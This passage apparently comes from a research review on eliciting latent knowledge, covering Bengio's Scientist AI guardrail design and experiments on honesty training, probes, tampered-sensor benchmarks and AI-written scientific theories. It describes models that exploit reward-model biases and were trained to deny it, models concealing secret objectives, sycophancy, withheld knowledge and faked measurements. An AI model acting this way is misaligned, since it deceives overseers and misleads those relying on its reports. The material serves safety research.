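The system can also predict without using the explanation much. The paper allows the Predictor to answer without the Explainer, and compares this to quick intuition. Even when the Explainer takes part, the Predictor has access to the context, so it could ignore the explanation, as a capable reader could in the knowledge bottleneck.

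The Scientist AI has an advantage over the knowledge bottleneck here, because the chemists can ask about statements that the Explainer left out. If they ask in factual syntax whether vapor makes the meter read high, an honest Predictor gives B a high probability. But this helps only if sentences in factual syntax mean what they appear to mean.

### Why facts should explain what people say

The first of two further arguments about meaning supports an assumption the paper calls factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10). The assumption is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give a central role to facts about the world rather than facts about who said what.

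Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why a model of what people say should include facts about the world. First, people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes those causes predicts what people say better than one that starts from the statements. Second, a single fact, such as a compound's having a certain property, can explain statements in many places, which a model of the statements alone would have to explain one at a time. Third, facts constrain one another more than records of statements do, since two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said will both still be true. Bengio adds that scientists also build their theories this way, rather than explaining events by combining sentences of the form "somebody said that this causes that".

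The assumption is weaker than it looks, because a person's beliefs are also facts about the world. The immediate cause of the chemist's report is the chemist's belief that the catalyst works. A causal model could satisfy the assumption by explaining every report at the plant through what chemists believe, without representing what happens in the reactor. Bengio and colleagues could answer that the beliefs also have causes. The chemists believe the catalyst works because the meter reads high, and the meter reads high because of the vapor. That answer is convincing when the data include the readings, but less so when the only data are people's opinions and those opinions come mostly from other people.

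### A complexity argument about meanings

The Predictor might represent the right facts but attach the wrong sentences to them. Bengio and colleagues say that skill with language doesn't by itself guarantee that a latent sentence refers to what people intend. In Remark 4.7, they reply that many kinds of evidence anchor the meaning, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements, and claims by different authors at different times. The same words also name both the fact and the content of people's claims about it, so the most compact solution is to learn one meaning and use it for both. A different, hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe and would usually explain the evidence less well.

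The complexity argument about reporters also applies to the meanings of sentences, where it makes arbitrary drift unlikely. Suppose "the yield rose" came to mean that the yield rose unless the fan was running on a Tuesday. The Predictor would have to store the exception and would then fit the records worse. If the exception took 50 bits to store, a prior proportional to 2^(−L) would make the ordinary meaning about 10^15 times as probable as the altered one, even before counting the worse fit.

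But a complexity penalty favored the human simulator because it is simple to specify once a predictor models people, and the Scientist AI's Predictor must model people very well. Bengio and colleagues claim that the Predictor keeps all of a language model's ability to predict text. It can find the probability of the next word in any unfinished text by assigning a probability to the statement that the text continues with that word.

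### What "true" could come to mean

The corresponding failure in this design would be for "X is true" to mean "X would be recorded as fact". The two meanings agree on every verified fact in the training data, because each of those statements is both true and recorded as fact. They can differ on latent statements, which have no labels. The Predictor can also specify the second meaning briefly, because the formal model already has variables for which statements enter the dataset. The Predictor needs those variables to reason about how the data were collected.

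The rest of the data would determine whether the second meaning wins. The next table uses two invented figures, 300 bits for describing how the yield behaves and 50 bits for pointing to the Predictor's model of what the pipeline records.

| Data about the plant | "The yield rose" means that it rose | It means that the pipeline would record a rise | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists' reports only | 300 bits | 50 bits | Would be recorded |
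| Reports, meter readings and product weights | 300 bits | 350 bits | Rose |

If the data contain only reports, the Predictor can predict them from a model of what chemists believe and write, so representing the real yield takes extra bits. To predict the weights, however, it has to represent the real yield. It then uses the 300 bits under either meaning, and the pointer adds 50 more. The argument from description length is therefore strong where instruments record many effects of a fact, and weak where people's statements are almost the only evidence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the topics he would like the system to address have no ground truth, and that the evidence on them is mainly people's statements.

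Bengio and colleagues have several replies. One is Requirement 4.6, which makes the Predictor distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone made it. This rules out the crudest confusion, reading "X is true" as "someone said X", but it doesn't rule out reading it as "X would be recorded as fact", because that also differs from any particular person having said X.

They also expect factual statements to obey logic. This counts against the simplest form of the rival meaning, because on most open questions the pipeline would record neither a claim nor its negation, so the two probabilities would both be near zero instead of adding up to 1. But a slightly longer version, "if the pipeline had to record either X or its negation, it would record X", would meet that expectation. As with the probes that Farquhar and colleagues studied, consistency between a statement and its negation doesn't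 determine what either one refers to.

Bengio and colleagues' third reply is that the Predictor should be uncertain when the evidence for a meaning is weak. If "the yield rose" could refer to either the reactor or the records, and the two interpretations give different answers, the ideal response is a probability between those answers. The chemists would at least not receive a confident falsehood. But this describes how the Predictor ought to behave, and Bengio and colleagues say it would come from an adequate understanding of language. They call both that understanding (Assumption 4.11) and factual latent dominance premises to test.

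### Tests of the assumptions

In Remark 4.12, Bengio and colleagues propose tests for both premises. To test factual latent dominance, researchers could read samples of the Explainer's proposals and see how often they appeal to facts. They could also compare the Predictor's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people have claimed, across many contexts.

The researchers suggest testing the meanings of factual sentences with pairs of questions that differ in one respect. They could change only the syntax, rephrase or translate a statement, or check whether the probabilities are consistent for statements that contradict or imply each other. They could also use factual syntax for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as claims.

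At the plant, one such pair would be "the yield rose" and "the chemists reported that the yield rose". If the Predictor gives the first a probability of 0.03 and the second 0.99, it is not simply repeating the chemists' claim. If it gives both 0.99, it may be repeating the claim, or the yield may have risen and the Predictor learned that it did. The researchers can tell which only if they know from another source whether the yield rose. They could keep the product weights out of the training data and use them to grade the Predictor, much as Friedl and colleagues' trainers used a second weather station. Paraphrases and translations would help less with this failure, because the records would probably support the same conclusion in any wording.

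In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published in November 2025, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of latent variables drift. He suggested evaluations that compare these meanings with those an ordinary language model would give. Such evaluations should detect a Predictor that uses words strangely, but they would be much less likely to detect one that takes "true" to mean "what careful people would record", because the ordinary model learned its meanings from text those people wrote.

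LawZero plans to begin with experiments on honesty. Bengio described two kinds to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Deception benchmarks would show whether honesty improves, but they would not by themselves show whether a theory about an unmeasured quantity is honest.

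### What remains hidden

Bengio and colleagues say that the design only partly mitigates ELK. Its guarantees cover beliefs that the system can put into sentences. The Predictor's network could also contain beliefs that no available statement expresses, so the Explainer would never reveal them. Severe ontology mismatch would cause this. For example, if the Predictor forecasts protein folding from regularities that have no names, people can't ask about them.

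The Predictor could also withhold conclusions that ordinary language can express. The standard that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution restricts only confident answers. For example, a Predictor violates it by being more than 95% sure of a statement to which the ideal posterior gives less than 90%. If the Predictor has worked out in its hidden layers that vapor affects the meter, but gives that statement a probability of 0.5 when asked, it withholds this conclusion without violating the standard.

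In the talk, Bengio turns the Predictor into a classifier that outputs "true" if the probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0 and "unknown" otherwise. Its training examples are things that people can deduce with their own methods and computers. A very capable system might discover better methods and learn to report what it finds with them. In the worst case he describes, it would affirm only what people would say can be deduced, and output "unknown" for everything else it had worked out.

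### Why this might be enough for safety

Bengio thinks a guardrail can tolerate the worst case because only its confident "yes" answers need to be reliable. Before another AI takes an action, the guardrail checks whether the probability of harm is below some limit. If the answer is a confident yes, the action can go ahead. If the answer is "unknown", the guardrail blocks the action, so withheld knowledge makes the guardrail less useful but causes no harm.

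Future harm is rarely certain, and the data may neither prove nor disprove that an action will cause it, so he asks about the probability of harm instead. A claim such as "the probability of harm, given the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95" is mathematical, so it is true or false even if nobody has enough computing power to check it. The classifier can then answer confidently about the probability while remaining uncertain whether the harm will occur.

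The case for trusting confident answers assumes that the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior on the kinds of question it receives in use. Under that assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become rare as computation increases. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already supplies most of the result. The result still allows mistakes on rare questions, and it measures mistakes against the posterior, which can itself be wrong. If "true" has come to mean "would be recorded as fact", a confident "true" can be false in the ordinary sense, and the asymmetry that Bengio relies on disappears.

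A separate safety argument doesn't depend on solving ELK. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might slowly damage the mental health of 100 users while a guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each, making 10,000 errors in all. Suppose that, among Predictors with similar training loss, 1% make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't assume independence in their theorem. They also see no reason for training to favor the rare Predictors that make all these errors, because it never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

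### Whether it is enough for science

A single error can produce a wrong theory; it doesn't take 10,000 independent ones. If the Predictor wrongly accepts that the yield rose, its false answers about the waste and the meter follow from that mistake. On the same illustrative figure, the chance of that mistake would be one in a hundred. The safety theorem wasn't meant to cover this case. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they argue that an error in meaning is dangerous only if it is coordinated toward harm. But a scientist who publishes theory C has been misled even if nobody gets hurt.

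The next table compares three systems at the plant. The first reports everything it has worked out, the second is Bengio's worst case, and the third is a human simulator. The table assumes that the chemists can't deduce B from their records and that the second system's confident answers are reliable.

| Statement | Reports all it has worked out | Bengio's worst case | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
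| The readings jump within seconds | True | True | True |
| The catalyst raises the yield | False | Unknown | True |
| Vapor makes the meter read high | True | Unknown | False |

The worst case is much better than a human simulator, because the system never labels the wrong theory as true. An "unknown" about the catalyst could prompt the chemists to question a belief they took for granted. But that answer is useful only if the system doesn't return "unknown" for nearly everything. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the result would probably be low confidence if the factual syntax carried over poorly to subjects without verified facts.

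A guardrail can treat the system's silence as a reason to wait. But people use a theory writer to learn what they couldn't have deduced themselves, and in the worst case the system leaves that out. It would then check existing science reliably but contribute little new.

Uncertain answers can still help scientists choose experiments. Bengio points out that a good probabilistic predictor can estimate an experiment's information gain, the amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty. If the Predictor gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, weighing the product would settle the question and gain 1 bit. The chemists could therefore choose that experiment without the system ever affirming B. But if the Explainer doesn't suggest vapor as a possibility, they have to think of it themselves.

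## Experiments on language models that know more than they say

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on their design, but other researchers have trained ordinary language models on flawed or limited feedback and then tested whether the models answer truthfully. These researchers know the right answers but keep them out of training, so they can check whether a model learned to report honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove only that a dishonest reporter is possible, so experiments like these are needed to find out how often one appears.

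### Training under several grades of oversight

Trainers rarely have a perfect evaluator, but they may know what is wrong with the ones they have. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the model is in use, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model gives answers that this evaluator would rate highly. They present the method partly as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

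In one experiment, the model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct. A suggestibility score, s, set how much the evaluator rewarded agreement:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three ways, nine times each. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

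| Descriptions in training | False-positive rate (accepting wrong answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different results. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the description, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

The experiment is easier than ELK in one respect, because its training sometimes rewarded the model for contradicting the user. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, and the description showed when this applied. The strict evaluator in the test only extended that pattern. In the SmartVault, no training case rewards a reporter for contradicting what people believe.

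In the other experiment, every training example was slanted. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labelled responses to political prompts, written from two progressive and two conservative editorial positions, and then asked it for responses under the label "UNBIASED". Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 64.8% of these responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training, although the original model also refused more often. The grader is closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

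At the chemical plant, trainers could label each rating of a theory by whether the chemist who gave it had seen only the yield meter or had also weighed the product. They could then ask for a theory that would satisfy someone who could see inside the reactor. The theory writer might put what the predictor knows about the vapor into words, or it might write what the most careful chemist in the training data would have accepted. The addition experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because a careful person and the model both know the sum.

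### A second personality that reviews the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a second, honest personality into a model using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, so it can't affect the answer. It is then switched on, and the model writes a review as the honest personality, ending in "pass" or "fail".

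For training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to produce misbehavior. It then reviewed the responses, knowing which instructions had produced each one. Dietz and colleagues designed this to keep the model being trained from becoming a human simulator, which here would mean imitating the reviewer. If someone who saw only the response could have written the training reviews, the model's easiest strategy would be to imitate that person.

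They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had given a known fault. The model exploits invented biases in a reward model, such as higher scores for putting country populations in parentheses, and further training taught it never to admit this. Half of the test responses showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
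| The faulty model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The best honest personality | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The headline figure of 96% is the average in the last row. The paper compares it with a baseline near 0%, but that baseline counts only biased responses, and the faulty model's own average is 50%. The ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison. It had never learned the biases, yet it identified nearly half the biased responses from the text alone, so the text contains more clues than the phrase "invisible to external observers" suggests.

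The remaining gap is large, and clues in the text don't easily explain the reviews. Many of the reviews name the invented bias behind a response, although none of the biases appeared in the reviewer's training. A version trained without topics related to reward hacking had the same 96.0% average. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report results for the best of two to four wordings of the review request.

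The best version also reprocesses the whole conversation with the adapter on. Another version reads the internal states the model computed while answering, which is closer to a reporter that reads a predictor. This second version averaged 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

Dietz and colleagues warn that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable when an outside model writes the training reviews. To estimate this reliance, they trained two versions of a Gemma model, one to review its own responses and one to review a Qwen model's, and then paired the responses with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's own responses and by 4.5 for Qwen's. Since Gemma had no intentions behind Qwen's responses, they attribute 4.5 points of the 9.2-point drop to shortcuts and the other 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call this division approximate,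 and some of the difference could come from the two reviewers' different training data.

The method did poorly at detecting made-up statistics unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model exploiting a bias represents that it is doing so, while a model that invents a number may never represent the number as false. Theory C, which adds seven patches to the claim that the catalyst raises the yield, could resemble the invented number. If the theory writer adds patches until the theory fits the readings, without using what the predictor has learned, it may never represent the theory as false, and the method would then have nothing to detect.

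### Admitting small errors and large secrets

Another form of honesty training begins with questions whose answers anyone can check. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school facts. In each conversation, the model gave a right or wrong answer and then, when asked, truthfully said whether it was right. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only flights on one expensive airline.

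When Li and colleagues questioned the original model, it always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one and rarely claimed one when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives found with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

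They also tested whether the training answers have to be true or only have to match what the model believes. They chose hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, then trained the model either to call that answer false or to call it true. The factually correct training mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives, while the training that matched the model's beliefs restored much of it.

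This complicates any plan to train a theory writer on settled science. If the predictor relies on a rule of thumb, rewarding the correct textbook explanation teaches the theory writer to report something the predictor doesn't use. If the result carries over to theories, trainers should choose cases where the predictor uses the textbook explanation, but to find them they must already know something about how it makes its predictions.

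The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, so to answer honestly the model only had to repeat text it could read. Li and colleagues caution that objectives acquired through training may behave differently. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow its developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%), which may account for some of the confessions.

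*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that language models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. The models gave very stable answers, so asking again would not have revealed this. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make good decisions long before they could faithfully report how they made them, and the ability to report then appeared suddenly. A theory writer could therefore fail an early test of honesty because it can't yet describe the predictor, even if it would learn to do so with more training.

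### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

Researchers can also use a probe to read a model's internal state instead of relying on its answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A probe trained on other kinds of logical argument separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper concludes that the knowledge wasn't hidden and describes the model's answers as a miscalibrated readout. A gap between what a model computes and what it answers therefore doesn't prove that it is a human simulator.

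Canavan and colleagues tested how well such probes carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They trained one on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. On math problems, the most damaging distraction was somebody's opinion, which is what a human simulator reports. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, but by less than 2 when only the tense changed.

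The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about math. A confident "the yield rose" from a probe at the plant would therefore not show that the predictor had determined whether it did. A method also cannot find a concept that nothing prompts the model to use. In a test reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method was told only to find the better poem, and it did no better than guessing.

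### Earlier tests with planted errors and tampered sensors

The 2026 work builds on two sets of experiments from 2023. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, 8 on each of 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

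The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where the truth and the model's output give the same labels, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, where the two differ. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, so it recovered about 75% of the gap between them. With the same training data, probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but some on later layers followed the model's output.

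*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the SmartVault written in Python. A program puts a diamond in a vault, and a protector and a robber then alter the vault. Three measurements report the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and a printed description of its contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

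The researchers trained models to predict the measurements, then tried to distinguish real successes from faked ones. They had labels only for a trusted set of examples without tampering. Besides the vault, they used stories about an AI with a profit target, descriptions of modified texts, and computer functions that might be wrong but still pass their tests.

One of their methods trains a probe to recognize failed tampering, where the measurements disagree, and then looks for the same signs in cases where they all agree. This worked best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the truth. No method helped much on the computer functions. On the stories, a probe trained on the trusted cases did worse than guessing. It scored well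 below 0.5, which means it usually ranked fakes above real successes.

Mallen and colleagues objected that Roger's models had never been taught the truth, which makes them a weaker stand-in for a capable AI that knows it. Mallen's own models had learned the truth from Alice. Some later researchers, such as Canavan and colleagues, have used more distracting data, and others have let the model explain itself. Dietz and colleagues tested an honest personality and probes on topics absent from training. The personality was right 90.6% of the time and the probes 81.0%.

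### Simplicity and penalties

None of these experiments tests whether penalizing complexity or computation time changes which kind of reporter training produces. Dietz and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights in their probes, but only to find the most accurate setting, and they report results for that setting alone. Mallen and colleagues penalized large weights in some probes but kept the penalty fixed. They also compared two ways of creating the quirky models. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap when they changed the models through small LoRA adapters and 69% when they changed all the weights. This suggests that limiting changes to the predictor helps, but it doesn't show what happens when trainers limit the reporter.

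The probes are very short, fast reporters. Each multiplies the numbers in one layer by fixed weights and adds up the results. That is too little computation to reason from camera footage as a person would. But a probe can still find where the model has already computed what Bob would say, just as a short pointer can locate a predictor's model of people. The probes' success shows that translation can take little computation when a network already represents the answer in a simple form.

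Harris and colleagues discuss whether networks' tendency to learn simple rules first could favor honesty, but they do not test it. If honesty is the simplest rule that fits the feedback, a model might learn it and avoid the trainers' mistakes. The paper cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. But agreeing with the user is also a simple rule, and it earns a lot of reward.

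### What planted knowledge can show about theories

Researchers deliberately put most of this hidden knowledge into the models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to conceal a keyword, such as "gold", or the user's gender. Planting a secret lets researchers check whether they have recovered it, but people could already put that secret into words. Even where the knowledge came from a model's original training, as with addition, people have the same concepts. These experiments therefore don't test ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts differ from people's.

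Probes are most useful for the closed questions that a theory answers. Chemists could train a probe for "the yield rose" on plants where someone had weighed the product, then apply it to the predictor's state at the plant with the yield meter. If the probe indicates that the yield didn't rise but the theory writer produces C, the chemists have a reason to distrust C. But if every training plant had an accurate meter, "the meter reads high" would fit the labels just as well as "the yield rose". The chemists would need some plants where the two differ, or signs of a faulty meter like the disagreements that Roger and colleagues used.

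Open-ended reports are closer to theories. Dietz and colleagues switched on the honest personality in an empty conversation and asked it to describe itself. It often listed the biases it had learned, although it had not been trained to do so. When asked about other languages, it said it requested tips when answering in German and gave excessive compliments when answering in Chinese. They give examples but don't report how complete the lists are or how many of the listed biases are made up.

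## Experiments in which AI systems write theories

A theory writer can report a predictor's theory only if the predictor relies on one. Researchers who test short answers usually plant the knowledge themselves, so they know it is there. But a predictor trained only on measurements might forecast well by using many unrelated shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in predictions of planetary orbits, where the right theory is Newton's law of gravitation.

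### A predictor of orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. Its forecasts for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

To find out whether the network used Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. The law is F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already worked with forces should need few examples. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

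They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, turned the network's answers into a law. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on the answers of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law all five times.

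Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well without fully modeling what lies behind its data. Networks trained on game records nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. A network doesn't need to distinguish between two such boards to predict which moves are legal. Similarly, a model that predicts the yield meter's readings could learn only the sum of the true yield and the meter's error, if nothing in its data depended on how much of that sum was error.

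### Two objections to the orbit study

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to examine. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its internal state. On 50 test sets outside the training conditions, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and an average of 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance, but its record of mass remained.

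Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but fits the five strange laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues sampled star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's for that test.

Internò and colleagues also used symbolic regression to turn the probe's output into formulas. In a simulation of turbulent gas, they got an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, where the true figure is 1.5. For the orbits, they got a 1/r² term plus a leftover term. This is closer to Newton's law than Vafa's formulas are, but it doesn't multiply the inverse square by the masses. In a simulated supernova, the networks forecast badly and the probes found little trace of the energy. Symbolic regression still returned a formula, which was physically wrong. Fine-tuning hid the problem by training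 the networks on the task afresh, which raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71. A theory writer that must always produce a theory could similarly hide how little a predictor has learned.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) accept that Vafa's network failed to learn Newton's theory, and attribute the failure to its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then probed the network for the forces in Newton's theory and the dimensions of the ellipse in Kepler's.

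| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Theory Liu and colleagues attribute to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Newton's |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Kepler's |

The bottom row weakens the case that Internò and colleagues make. An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so a force probe can score above 0.91 even on a network that apparently works with ellipses. The two tests used different data, and Internò's was harder because it went outside the training conditions. Still, a high score on a force probe doesn't establish that the network uses forces. Vafa and colleagues had warned that if several descriptions of the world can be read from a network, a probe can't determine which one the network uses. Their warning also applies to the last column of the table, which rests on probes too.

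### What an honest theory of the orbits would be

In the SmartVault, the predictor knows whether the diamond is there, and the problem is getting it to report this. The orbit studies raise a more basic problem, which is that a predictor may have no explanation to report. It can predict where Mars will be next year without relying on any law that explains why.

If Liu and colleagues are right about their networks, an honest theory from the network given 100 positions would describe ellipses. A theory stating Newton's law would be true but would misdescribe how that network makes its forecasts. A reader of that theory might trust the forecasts for a planet passing close to a second star, where no single ellipse fits the path. The network also had lower prediction errors than the one given 2 positions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who choose predictors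 by accuracy alone could therefore choose the network whose theory explains less.

If Vafa and colleagues are right about their predictor, an honest report would be a long list of rules of thumb and the conditions where each applies, much like theory C and its patches. Penalizing long theories would then push the theory writer toward a neat law that the predictor doesn't use.

Other predictors do seem to learn compact regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Kepler's relation between a planet's frequency and the size of its orbit has an exponent of −1.5, and frequencies read from the network's internal state gave −1.4991. The training data probably matter too. Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees a causal model only when a system performs well under many interventions, and all these networks were trained only on observations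 of orbits. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects to training a predictor first and interpreting it later, because interpretation explains the model, which may not resemble the world, and comes too late to influence what the model learns.

### Ratings and later papers

The orbit studies scored theories against a known law. Systems meant to produce new theories need another kind of score. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* evaluates a system called THEORIZER by a language model's rating of each law and by how well the law's predictions agree with papers published later.

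GPT-4.1 was told to write laws that were either accurate or novel, and it worked either from memory or from retrieved papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the laws from 1 to 10. For the second score, a language model derived about five predictions from each law. The researchers then searched for papers from the last six months of 2025 that tested these predictions, and made 16,713 comparisons with 4,554 papers. The support figure below is the average share of relevant papers that agreed with a prediction, leaving out predictions that no paper tested.

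| How GPT-4.1 wrote the laws | Plausibility | Specificity | Novelty | Support in later papers | Laws with any test | Model's own estimate that its laws hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 7.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accurate, from papers | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novel, from memory | 5.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novel, from papers | 6.3 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 61% | 16% | 76% |

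The four groups rank in the same order on plausibility as on support in later papers, so here the laws that a judge found more acceptable also predicted better on average. This comparison uses only four averages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the laws and evaluated the papers. Ratings for specificity and novelty were higher for the groups whose predictions did worst, so a developer who rewarded those two qualities would favor those groups.

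The 34% is also uncertain, because it is based on only the 34 laws that any paper had tested. Agreement with later papers is also an imperfect test of whether a law is true. As the paper acknowledges, researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so a popular false law may gather more support than it deserves. If other plants used the same kind of yield meter and published its readings as yields, later papers would tend to support theory A (the catalyst raises the yield).

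THEORIZER's evaluation doesn't compare any law with the computation that produced it. The closest measure is in the last column, which shows the model's estimates of whether its own laws would hold. The model predicted that most of its novel laws would hold, which suggests overconfidence more than a willingness to write laws it disbelieved. But the model was asked for these estimates too, so they may also reflect what people would accept rather than what it knows.

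### Rewarding interesting theories

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would search for interesting theories in cognitive science. One component would design psychology experiments. A second would simulate the participants, and the paper suggests using Centaur, a model trained on human behavior. A third would write theories as computer programs. A language-model critic would then score each result on its novelty, the simplicity of its best explanation, whether it showed distinctive qualitative patterns and whether it suggested a principle that applies elsewhere. Those scores would guide the next round of experiments.

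The article is a proposal, so it has no figures on how well the critic's highest-scoring theories would predict human behavior. The critic's criteria mix appeal with qualities that matter for prediction, such as simplicity. The highest-scoring theories would go on to experiments with people, which should rule out attractive theories that are false, but a true theory that the critic scored as dull might never be tested.

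Jagadish and colleagues worry about "persuasive-looking results that are scientifically hollow" and about systems that learn to produce superficial weirdness for the critic. They would therefore combine novelty with other goals, including robustness and the ability to explain several phenomena at once, but they leave open how to weigh them. Using Centaur to simulate participants adds another risk, because it may behave like a person for the wrong reasons. The system could then write a good theory of Centaur and present it as a theory of people.

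Two systems use prediction instead. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, in which language-model agents argue for competing theories and design experiments to tell them apart. AutoCog recruits people online and scores each theory on how well it generates their behavior. The system in *auto-psych* (2026) chooses experiments by their expected information gain. Its critic simulates data from the best current theory, computes a statistic, and checks whether the human data give a similar value. A theory can't pass by sounding good, although the critic still has to pick statistics that would reveal the theory's faults.

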